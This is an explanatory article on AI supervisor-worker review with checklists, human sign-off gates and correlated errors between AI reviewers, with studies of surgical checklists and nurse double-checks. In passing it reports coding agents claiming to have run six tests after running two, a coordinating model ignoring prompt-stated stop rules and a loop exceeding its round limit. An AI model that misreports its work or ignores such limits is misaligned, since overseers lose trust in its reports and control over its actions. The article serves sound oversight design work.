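# AI supervisor-worker review with checklists and human sign-off

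## How the workflow operates, step by step

In AI supervisor-worker review, one AI model does a task and fills in a checklist about it, a second model reviews the checklist and the work, and a person approves before the next step runs. This is meant to catch small honest mistakes, such as a wrong setting, a stale file path or a misspelled name, before later steps build on them. AI models now carry out long chains of steps in which each step uses files from the one before, so a wrong value in an early file can spoil days of later work without any visible failure. The workflow does not address models that deliberately evade oversight.

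The worker is the model that does the task, and the supervisor is the model that reviews the work, finishing before the person decides anything. The checklist is a fixed list of items, each with an expected value, an observed value and evidence for the observed value, such as a line number in a file. A gate is a point where work stops until a named reviewer lets it continue, and sign-off is the person's recorded approval at a gate.

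Human sign-off makes a person responsible for the work, as well as adding another check. Aalto University's course page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. *A-SAW* (2026) describes a workflow for drafting software architecture documents in which a draft carries the name of the model that generated it until a practitioner signs it and takes responsibility for it. But a person can sign without having checked much, and the obvious danger at this step is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's judgement without checking it.

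The design combines older practices. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *dual authorization* as a system that requires at least two authorised people for sensitive actions, each able to detect incorrect procedures. In code inspection, programmers read a colleague's code before it is added to the product, often using a list of common defects. Independent verification goes further and gives the checking to a separate team. According to a 2026 blog post from Quilt, a data company, that practice is forty years old, and the checkers have separate funding and management where the stakes are highest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, traces the idea of separate checking to peer review and editing, reasoning that people are biased towards their own work. These precedents don't show whether two AI models are as independent of each other as two people are.

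### An invented training run

In this invented example, a researcher wants to train an existing language model further on customer-support messages from November. The worker's brief is to produce two files, a configuration file that the training software reads when it starts and a one-page report on the planned run. The report credits Ingrid Halvorsen, who prepared the data. The run starts after the gate and takes three days on eight rented processors.

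The worker starts from October's configuration file and makes four mistakes:

- It sets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers, to 0.0002. The brief gives 0.00002.
- It leaves the data path pointing at October's folder.
- It adds a setting that should end the run after three tests in a row without improvement, but types the setting's name (its key) as `early_stoping_patience`, with one "p" missing.
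- It credits "Ingrid Halverson" in the report.

None of these mistakes causes a crash. The learning rate is a valid number, October's folder exists, and Halverson is a real surname that a spell-checker may well accept. The software ignores the misspelled key and uses its default, which is never to stop early. This is common behaviour. Pydantic, a widely used Python library for validating data, ignores unknown fields unless a programmer sets it to forbid them. The first three mistakes are misconfigurations, meaning settings that the software accepts but nobody intended.

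The researcher first writes the brief and fills in the "expected" column of the checklist. The worker produces the two files, then fills in what it observed and where. Ordinary software then runs deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time. Here they confirm only that the files open and the data folder exists. Finally, the supervisor opens both files and compares each checklist item with their contents.

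| Item | Expected | Worker's entry | In the file | Supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 (config, line 4) | 0.0002 | Fail: ten times too high |
| Batch size (examples per training step) | 64 | 64 (config, line 5) | 8 per processor | Fail: 8, not 64 |
| Training data | November folder | Latest folder, opens correctly (config, line 7) | October folder | Fail: last month's data |
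| Random seed | 17 | 17 (config, line 9) | 17 | Pass |
| Early stopping | After 3 tests without improvement | 3 (config, line 12) | `early_stoping_patience: 3` | Pass |
| Output folder | `runs/2026-11` | `runs/2026-11` (config, line 15) | `runs/2026-11` | Fail: folder does not exist |
| Name in report | Ingrid Halvorsen | Ingrid Halvorsen (report, paragraph 2) | Ingrid Halverson | Fail: spelling differs |

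The supervisor finds three of the four mistakes. It misses the fourth, in the early-stopping row, because the number is right and the key is only one letter off. It also wrongly flags the total of 64, which is correct for eight examples on each of eight processors, and the output folder, which the software creates when the run starts.

The researcher now gets a page that links to both files and lists the five failed rows, each beside the relevant line of the file, above the two passed rows. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, describes a fuller page that also includes the proposed change, its preconditions, the completed checks, a plan for staged rollout, the conditions for undoing the change, and pointers to the evidence. Quilt would add a way for the person to ask questions and a plain-language explanation, which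 neither the worker nor the supervisor should write. In an experiment in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged more accurately whether an agent had completed its task when they saw its work as a sequence of steps rather than a chat log.

The researcher dismisses the two false alarms with a note and sends the other three rows back to the worker. The worker corrects them, the supervisor checks the new versions, and the researcher signs off. The run starts with the right data and learning rate, and it will not stop early.

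Better evidence would have exposed the fourth mistake. The early-stopping item cited a line in the configuration file. If it had cited the settings that the software prints after loading that file, the row would have shown no early stopping, and the mismatch would have been as obvious as the October folder. Software that rejects unknown keys would have caught the mistake even earlier, without a model.

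### Recall, precision and F1

The table has enough data to compute the three measures that researchers mostly use to test reviewers. There were four real errors, and the supervisor raised five flags, three of them correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are real errors: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

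The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a reviewer usually needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. But a supervisor that failed all seven rows without reading them would have 100% recall and 57% precision, for an F1 of 0.73, which is higher than that of the supervisor in the example. The score is this high because more than half of the rows contain an error. With the same four errors among seventy rows, failing every row would score about 0.11. F1 figures from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless errors were about equally common in both. F1 also doesn't account for consequences. Dismissing a false alarm takes the researcher a minute, while the missed key could waste days of processor time.

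Computing recall requires knowing how many errors exist, so researchers deliberately plant them. Song planted five in each of 30 pieces of code and text, and counted a reviewer's finding as correct if it matched a planted error closely enough in location, wording and type. With this kind of scoring, a real flaw that wasn't planted counts as a false alarm, so measured precision may be lower than a user would judge it to be.

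### Small errors and errors of judgement

A small error is a local mistake that is easy to correct once somebody sees it. It can still do serious harm, since one missing zero can ruin a three-day run. All four mistakes in the example are small in this sense, and each could be found just by comparing it with the right value, which was already in the brief.

Checking the worker's settings against the brief can't reveal the researcher's errors of judgement in the brief itself. The learning rate of 0.00002 may have been a poor choice, or November may have been an unusual month that will skew the model. The worker would copy either value faithfully, and the row would pass.

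Some systems reserve certain decisions for people and have models check the work. In *VALG* (2026), a system of AI agents for research in machine-learning theory, human experts decide which gap in the literature to pursue and how to formulate the theorem. Model reviewers then check each part of the proof against explicit obligations, such as keeping to the stated assumptions. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a similar system for economic theory, halts until the researcher has chosen the model's equilibrium concept, regardless of what the automated reviews find.

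A subjective question can sometimes be broken into criteria that the supervisor can grade. In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic described replacing the question of whether a web design is good with four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality), and using scored examples to bring the supervisor's grades close to the author's own taste. Whoever writes the criteria then decides what counts as good, and their wording can also shape the work. In Anthropic's case, a phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one particular look.

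### Who writes the checklist, and when

In the example, the researcher wrote the expected values before the work began. If the worker had written them afterwards, working from October's file, it could easily have entered October's folder as both the expected and the observed value, and the row would have passed with perfect evidence. Quilt recommends writing the criteria first for this reason. It also recommends hiding some checks from the worker so that it does not aim only to satisfy the list.

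Writing expected values by hand takes time, but other arrangements take less. In Anthropic's system for building applications, before any code was written, the worker proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the supervisor reviewed the proposal, and the two went back and forth until they agreed. One stage of one project ended up with 27 criteria. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a workflow for coding agents that uses a standing list of defects for each stage, such as a verification that cannot run or an inexact path. A team writes the list once and reuses it on every job. The list can catch recurring kinds of defect, but it can't include requirements specific to one run, such as the need for November's data, so those still belong in the brief.

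### What the supervisor has in front of it

Every "observed" entry in the invented checklist looked fine, but the worker had reported the learning rate from the brief instead of the one in the file. A supervisor that read only the checklist would have passed all seven rows. Quilt describes the same problem in coding agents, which report running a set of six tests after running only two. Abdo and Brom call an agent's report of its changes "a claim rather than evidence".

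In *StateGate* (2026), a method for long chains of agent steps, the worker writes down its claimed progress, but a separate program keeps the authoritative record, which the worker has no permission to change. The validator accepts only real files on disk. The software in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) keeps the worker's account but links each task to the files the worker changed, so that the supervisor can check a claim of completion against them. Files are not enough to check some work, so Anthropic's supervisor clicked through the running application as a user would.

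A supervisor can also have too much information. If it works in the same session as the worker, it has the whole conversation, including every reason the worker gave for its choices. Fresh-context review takes place in a new session without that conversation. In Song's protocol, the user keeps the finished product, discards the conversation, and gives a new session only the product and a standard review prompt, which asks about accuracy, consistency, fitness for the setting, possible misreadings and omissions. The findings are then used to revise the work.

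That protocol, if applied strictly, would miss many of the errors in the training run. For example, October's folder is a valid path, and nothing in the configuration file contradicts it. The supervisor needs the expected values from the brief but not the worker's reasoning, and a checklist is a convenient way to pass on only the values. Keeping the two apart takes some discipline. Of the 81 review prompts that Abdo and Brom recovered, 39 contained extra text from the coordinating model, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier findings.

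A new session of the same model still has the same training. Cross-model review uses a different model from the one that did the work, to try to reduce correlated errors, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. For example, if the worker and supervisor both tend to overlook missing letters, a second reading of `early_stoping_patience` adds little. Quilt treats a fresh context as necessary and a second family of models as a worthwhile precaution that takes little effort. The effect of correlated errors can be calculated, as explained with the theory of layered checks.

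### Whether the supervisor may edit

The supervisor in Abdo and Brom's workflow has read-only tools. It names each defect and grades it as blocking, serious or an observation, but leaves the correction to the model that made the document. The supervisor in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* normally proposes follow-up tasks for a worker, but it may make minor edits itself when the work is an answer to a health question.

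Letting the supervisor edit files saves a round trip, and it would be harmless for the misspelled surname. But with the batch size, the supervisor would have changed 8 to 64 on each of eight processors, raising the total from the correct 64 to 512, and no second reviewer would have checked the change. If the supervisor can only flag problems, its false alarms take up some of the researcher's reading time but don't change the files.

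### What holds the gate shut

A gate can be a sentence in the worker's instructions or a program that withholds the next step. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes three ways to make an agent follow a process. The first is persuasion, which relies on instructions that the model may ignore. The second is front-loaded structure, which provides careful specifications and plans and then trusts the worker. The third is controls that the agent cannot edit. Hartman's system, Consort, uses such controls. Ordinary code decides which step comes next, and work does not advance until a person approves. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* documents a gate of this kind in a widely used scheduling program, where the task waits until a reviewer approves, rejects or requests changes.

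The workflow in Abdo and Brom relied almost entirely on persuasion. Its rules required work to stop whenever a file had changed without being declared. The coordinating model recorded such changes in 11 checks but stopped because of them in only four. Abdo and Brom also cite work by Dhruv and colleagues in which a loop ran for 67 rounds despite a 30-round limit that was stated only in the prompt.

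Software enforcement also has gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests checking whether the reviewer receives the required evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path, and whether a modified action needs renewed approval. In the training run, if a worker tidied the configuration file after sign-off, it would launch a version that nobody had approved. Quilt addresses this by storing each verdict with the exact version of the files reviewed.

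Someone also has to decide where to put the gates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns: approval before each consequential action, review after the action but before its results count, and a halt only when a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation. The invented workflow requires approval before the action because a mistake could waste three days of processor time. A gate at every saved file would give the researcher too many fragments to review. Quilt recommends reviewing a unit with a stated purpose and a checkable outcome, such as a function together with its tests, and would not use this kind of review at all for a one-line fix with a passing test.

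### When worker and supervisor disagree

The worker was right about the batch size, so it could reasonably have disputed the flag. Such a dispute between two models can go on for a long time, which costs money and delays the work, so most designs limit the number of rounds. *StateGate* gives the worker a list of what is missing and reruns the stage up to a set number of times. Quilt sends the dispute to a person when it reaches the limit, or immediately if the models disagree about the criteria rather than the work. It also mentions a third model that audits the supervisor.

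In *pAI-Econ-claude*, a failed gate pauses the run and reports the reason, the severity, the stage to return to and whether an override is allowed. The researcher may return to that stage, override the gate with a recorded justification, edit the output, or end the run. The recorded justification can later explain why the batch-size flag did not stop the run.

Agreement between the worker and the supervisor is harder to handle, because the person has no reason to look. False consensus is agreement between AI reviewers that the evidence does not support. In the early-stopping row, for example, the worker entered 3, the supervisor passed it, and the researcher saw only a passed row near the bottom of the page. A supervisor can also notice a problem and still approve the work, as in Anthropic's early runs, where it found real faults but decided they were not a big deal. Quilt proposes counting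 how often the person reverses the supervisor. This is a sensible measure of how disputes turn out, but it misses mistakes that both models passed and the person never checked. To measure those, a team has to count the errors found after sign-off.

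## What layered checks can catch in theory

Suppose a piece of work contains 100 errors. The supervisor finds a share s of them (its recall), and the person who signs off finds a share h. An error escapes if both miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning the errors the supervisor missed are no harder for the person to find than the rest, the chance of escape is (1 − s)(1 − h). With s = 0.5 and h = 0.4, that chance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so 30 of the 100 errors escape.

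Usually an error that gets past one checker is harder than average for the other too. To allow for this, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two checkers' scores. The chance that both miss is the product of their separate chances plus the covariance, which equals ρ times the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability 1 − s and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)), so:

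Chance of escape = (1 − s)(1 − h) + ρ√(s(1 − s)h(1 − h))

At ρ = 0.4 the added term is 0.4 × √0.06, or about 0.10, and about 40 errors escape instead of 30.

| Correlation ρ | Errors the supervisor misses | Of those, errors the person finds | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.82 (the maximum here) | 50 | 0 | 50 |

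The person finds 40 errors in every row, but at ρ = 0.4 the supervisor has already found 30 of them. A team that tests its supervisor and its people separately will learn s and h, but not how many errors escape both checks. The team can measure that by having both check the same planted errors.

Raising the supervisor's recall also reduces escapes. If ρ stays at 0.4 and recall rises from 50% to 70%, escapes fall from 40 to 27, a slightly larger drop than removing the correlation altogether would give. The formula holds whatever causes the correlation, but it assumes that somebody correctly fixes every error that either checker flags. If a researcher dismisses a correct flag, more errors escape than the formula predicts.

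### Checklist coverage

The supervisor's recall depends on what the checklist asks about. If a share c of errors falls under a listed item, then:

s = c × s_listed + (1 − c) × s_unlisted

If a checklist covers 70% of errors, and a supervisor finds 80% of the listed errors and 20% of the others, the supervisor's overall recall is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. It misses 38 of every 100 errors, and 24 of those 38 are unlisted, although unlisted errors are only 30% of the total.

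With these numbers, every extra 10 points of coverage adds 6 points of recall, as long as the supervisor reads the longer list equally well, which it may not. If coverage rises to 90% but recall on listed items drops to 65%, overall recall is 60.5%, slightly lower than with the shorter list.

### The cost of false alarms

A supervisor can have high recall and still waste most of the person's attention, because in careful work nearly everything it checks is correct. Suppose it checks 1,000 items, of which 2% are wrong. With 80% recall, it flags 16 of the 20 wrong items. If it also flags 5% of the 980 correct ones, that adds 49 false alarms. Only 16 of the 65 flags are real, a precision of about 25%. If 10% of the items were wrong, the same supervisor's precision would be 64%.

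Reading 65 flags is still much quicker than reading 1,000 items. But a person who has found three in four flags to be false may start dismissing them too quickly. Dismissing a quarter of the correct flags would cut the supervisor's useful recall from 80% to 60%.

With a second supervisor of the same quality, the review can either act on one flag or require both supervisors to agree. The table shows the flags from the same 1,000 items, first with independent supervisors and then with a correlation of 0.4 in both their misses and their false alarms.

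| Rule | Real errors flagged, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | Real errors flagged, ρ = 0.4 | False alarms, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 16 | 49 | 16 | 49 |
| Two, either may flag | 19 | 96 | 18 | 77 |
| Two, both must flag | 13 | 2 | 14 | 21 |

If the supervisors are independent, almost all of the flags they agree on are real, but if they are correlated at ρ = 0.4, most of those flags are false.

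### Gates between steps

Small error rates add up over a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 3% chance of introducing an error, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one error. If review catches half of the errors, each step's rate falls to 1.5% and the overall chance falls to 26%. Review would have to catch more than four fifths of the errors to reduce the overall chance to 10%.

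A single review at the end that caught half of the errors would give the same 26%, but gates between steps can catch errors earlier. By the end of a 20-step chain, an average of 9.5 later steps depend on the step that went wrong, and somebody may have to redo them all. The error may also be harder to find by then. In the training run, a reviewer at the first gate could compare the learning rate with the brief, whereas a reviewer at the end would have a disappointing model with many possible explanations.

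This calculation assumes that an early error doesn't make later ones more likely, an assumption that experiments on coding chains can test. It also leaves out needless stops. If the supervisor wrongly halts 5% of correct steps, a flawless 20-step chain has a 64% chance of stopping at least once. With a person at every gate, these interruptions can be a bigger burden than the errors when the work is low-stakes and reversible.

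### Why checkers miss the same errors

The classic evidence against independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The technique is worthwhile only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of such programs into the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signalling.

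*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases, where its answers were compared with those of a heavily tested reference program.

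Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, several students recognised only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points form a straight line. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers cannot explain them.

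Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small problem and had not shown N-version programming to be useless. Some proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A simple model explains how people who never communicate can fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program fails on input x. If two programmers chosen at random work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs:

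Chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value under independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely in practice. The paper illustrates this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. For very reliable programs, the difference can be much larger. In one calculated case, each program fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. Five independent versions would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but 17 are needed when difficulty is concentrated on a few inputs.

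The same reasoning applies to reviewers, with errors replacing inputs and the chance of missing an error replacing the chance of failure. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used a closely related model to study combinations of fault-finding methods. It showed that the value of a combination depends on how good each method is and on the dependence between them.

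A shared checklist can create that dependence by itself. The supervisor above finds 80% of listed errors and 20% of unlisted ones. If a person working from the same list finds 50% and 10%, the person's overall recall is 38%. The supervisor misses 38% of all errors and the person misses 62%, so the formula with ρ = 0 predicts 0.38 × 0.62, or about 24 escapes per 100 errors. But if the two miss errors independently within each group, 7 listed errors and 21.6 unlisted ones escape, or about 29, because both checkers are weak on unlisted errors. This is equivalent to a ρ of about 0.21.

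Reversing the person's strengths turns the correlation negative. A person who finds only 20% of the listed errors but 80% of the unlisted ones also finds 38% of all errors, yet only 16 errors escape. The 80% figure is optimistic, since many errors may be missing from the list because nobody thinks of them. Even so, the calculation supports asking the person to look at what the checklist leaves out rather than go through the same rows again.

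Deterministic checks work well alongside review by models and people. Models and people can both overlook the missing letter in `early_stoping_patience`, but software that compares keys exactly detects one missing letter as easily as ten.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture joint failure, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input. The escape formula is exact for a given set of errors, but its ρ applies only to that set. A value measured on misspelled names may be badly wrong for misconfigurations.

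### Correlated errors between language models

Language models make it easy to repeat the old programming experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, and had each model write in three languages. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced programs that passed the acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake, which programs from several companies' models made in all three languages.

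Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. This was mostly because voting overruled one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while no other program failed more than 1,000 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because at least two of their programs were wrong together.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first dataset and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and their errors relative to human ratings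 also correlated. Models from the same company tended to agree more on errors in the multiple-choice data. Pairs of more accurate models also tended to agree more on errors in all three datasets, even after accounting for the company.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ, which depends on how often the models are wrong together. They matter for review because a model that grades without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade the others, and the grader overrated models less accurate than itself. A checklist with expected values removes part of the problem because the supervisor can compare an entry with the brief instead of relying on its own answer.

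*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity between models with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right. The score subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. It is 0 for unrelated models, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, more accurate models were more similar to models of about the same accuracy from other developers.

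Nine models also graded the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the similar models were often the better ones. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. One grader from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. The study shows an association, not a cause, and its measure of similarity comes only from multiple-choice questions.

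Two studies from 2026 report correlations between right-or-wrong scores, the kind of ρ used in the escape formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the nine judges provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people were divided, so some of the errors are debatable.

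In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If each judge is wrong on about 8% of pairs, the escape formula implies that two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.6%, but two judges with a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8%. The second model therefore removes less than half of the first one's errors, while an independent one would remove more than nine tenths.

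Both figures are for pairs of models, whereas the ρ of 0.4 in the worked example is for a model and a person. A model and a person may share fewer blind spots, but the person usually sees the supervisor's verdict first and may be influenced by it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some reason to expect a person to add more than a second model would. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These are correlations between sizes of error, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

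The pattern that Eckhardt and Lee described also appears in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where 15 models made rough numerical estimates. For a given question, the errors of separate attempts were almost uncorrelated. But the models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Asking again therefore averages out the random part of the error but not the part that comes from the question.

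It is unclear whether better models will fail more or less independently of one another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of the trend in multiple-choice answers. The failures were still far from independent. In a typical problem, about 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on unusual inputs such as maximum values. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when one model wrote all three.

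Different models are therefore better partners than copies of one model, at least for writing code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a similar sign in review, with a 52% overlap between two reviews by the same model and 37–46% between reviews by different models. But whether models come from different companies is a poor guide to their independence. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

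The correlation fell to 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, meaning a model that anyone can download and run. But the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, which offsets the benefit of choosing a weaker but different supervisor. By the escape formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, the same as two leading models from different companies. The small model would also raise many more false alarms.

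## Studies of checklists and double checks among people

Hospitals, airlines and software companies used checklists and second checkers long before language models existed, and researchers have measured some of the results. Two well-known studies of similar surgical checklists reached opposite conclusions. There is little evidence that having a second nurse check medication prevents errors, partly because nurses rarely do the check that the rules describe.

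### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, recent antibiotics and a count of the sponges.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. The hospitals ranged from Toronto General to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. Each had a local project leader, staff training and a full-time data collector.

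From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) tested checklists under ordinary conditions by comparing three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted one with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
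|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The Ontario changes are small enough to be due to chance. For deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. That is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with deaths falling by nearly half as they did in the first study.

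One possible explanation is that Ontario had less harm to prevent, since about 61% of its operations were day cases, compared with under 10% in the eight hospitals. That can't be the full explanation, because among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate started at 1.71%, slightly above the first study's baseline, and fell only to 1.58%.

Another possibility is that something besides the checklist improved results at the eight hospitals. Neither study had a control group. Haynes and colleagues noted that there could have been a Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is watching. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, which counts against the idea that the observer's presence alone caused the improvement, but the staff knew about the study either way.

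The results for individual hospitals suggest that the checklist helped in more than one way. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. There, the checklist seems to have worked as a reminder. At a hospital in a rich country, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked. That figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also made teams introduce themselves and discuss the operation beforehand, which none of the eight hospitals had done routinely. This may explain the improvement, but the researchers could not measure how well teams did it.

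Training is a third possible explanation. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues noted that, apart from the original study, the studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list. Training does not guarantee a benefit, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, includes an American study of 6,935 operations in which hospitals added team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery fell by about half, but deaths and other infections did not change significantly.

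### Ticking without checking

The remaining explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without doing the steps on it. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The eight-hospital study gives some reason to share his doubt, because only 57% of patients received all six tracked measures after the hospitals adopted the checklist, even with training and a data collector on site. That figure covers the care itself as well as the confirmation, so it isn't directly comparable with Ontario's.

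Urbach and colleagues also described a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams fully completed it, but did not fall when teams completed only part of it or none. Much of this difference is probably due to selection, because a team in an emergency has less time for the checklist and a patient who is more likely to die. The result is therefore weaker evidence for completing the checklist than it first appears.

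Studies of nurses show more directly that people tick items without checking them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports observations and interviews in children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. The second check had become a way to obtain the second signature, and the researchers called it "performative at best". Staff and time were short, and some nurses thought the check was pointless for a familiar drug and a familiar patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and a reviewer who reasoned the same way about a data folder would approve October's folder in November.

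In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any other item. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the common obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a record of a completed check is poor evidence that anyone was thinking while doing it.

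A sign-off log therefore tells a team how often people signed, which can be close to 100% however little they looked.

### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second person works from the original sources without knowing the first person's answer. In a primed check, the first person shares the answer, for instance by naming the drug and dose while holding out the syringe. A primed check risks confirmation bias, because the second person tends to see what the first has told them to expect.

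In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) measured how often each kind happens. Trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and gave step-by-step instructions for it. Nurses did an independent double check for 36 of these doses (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%.

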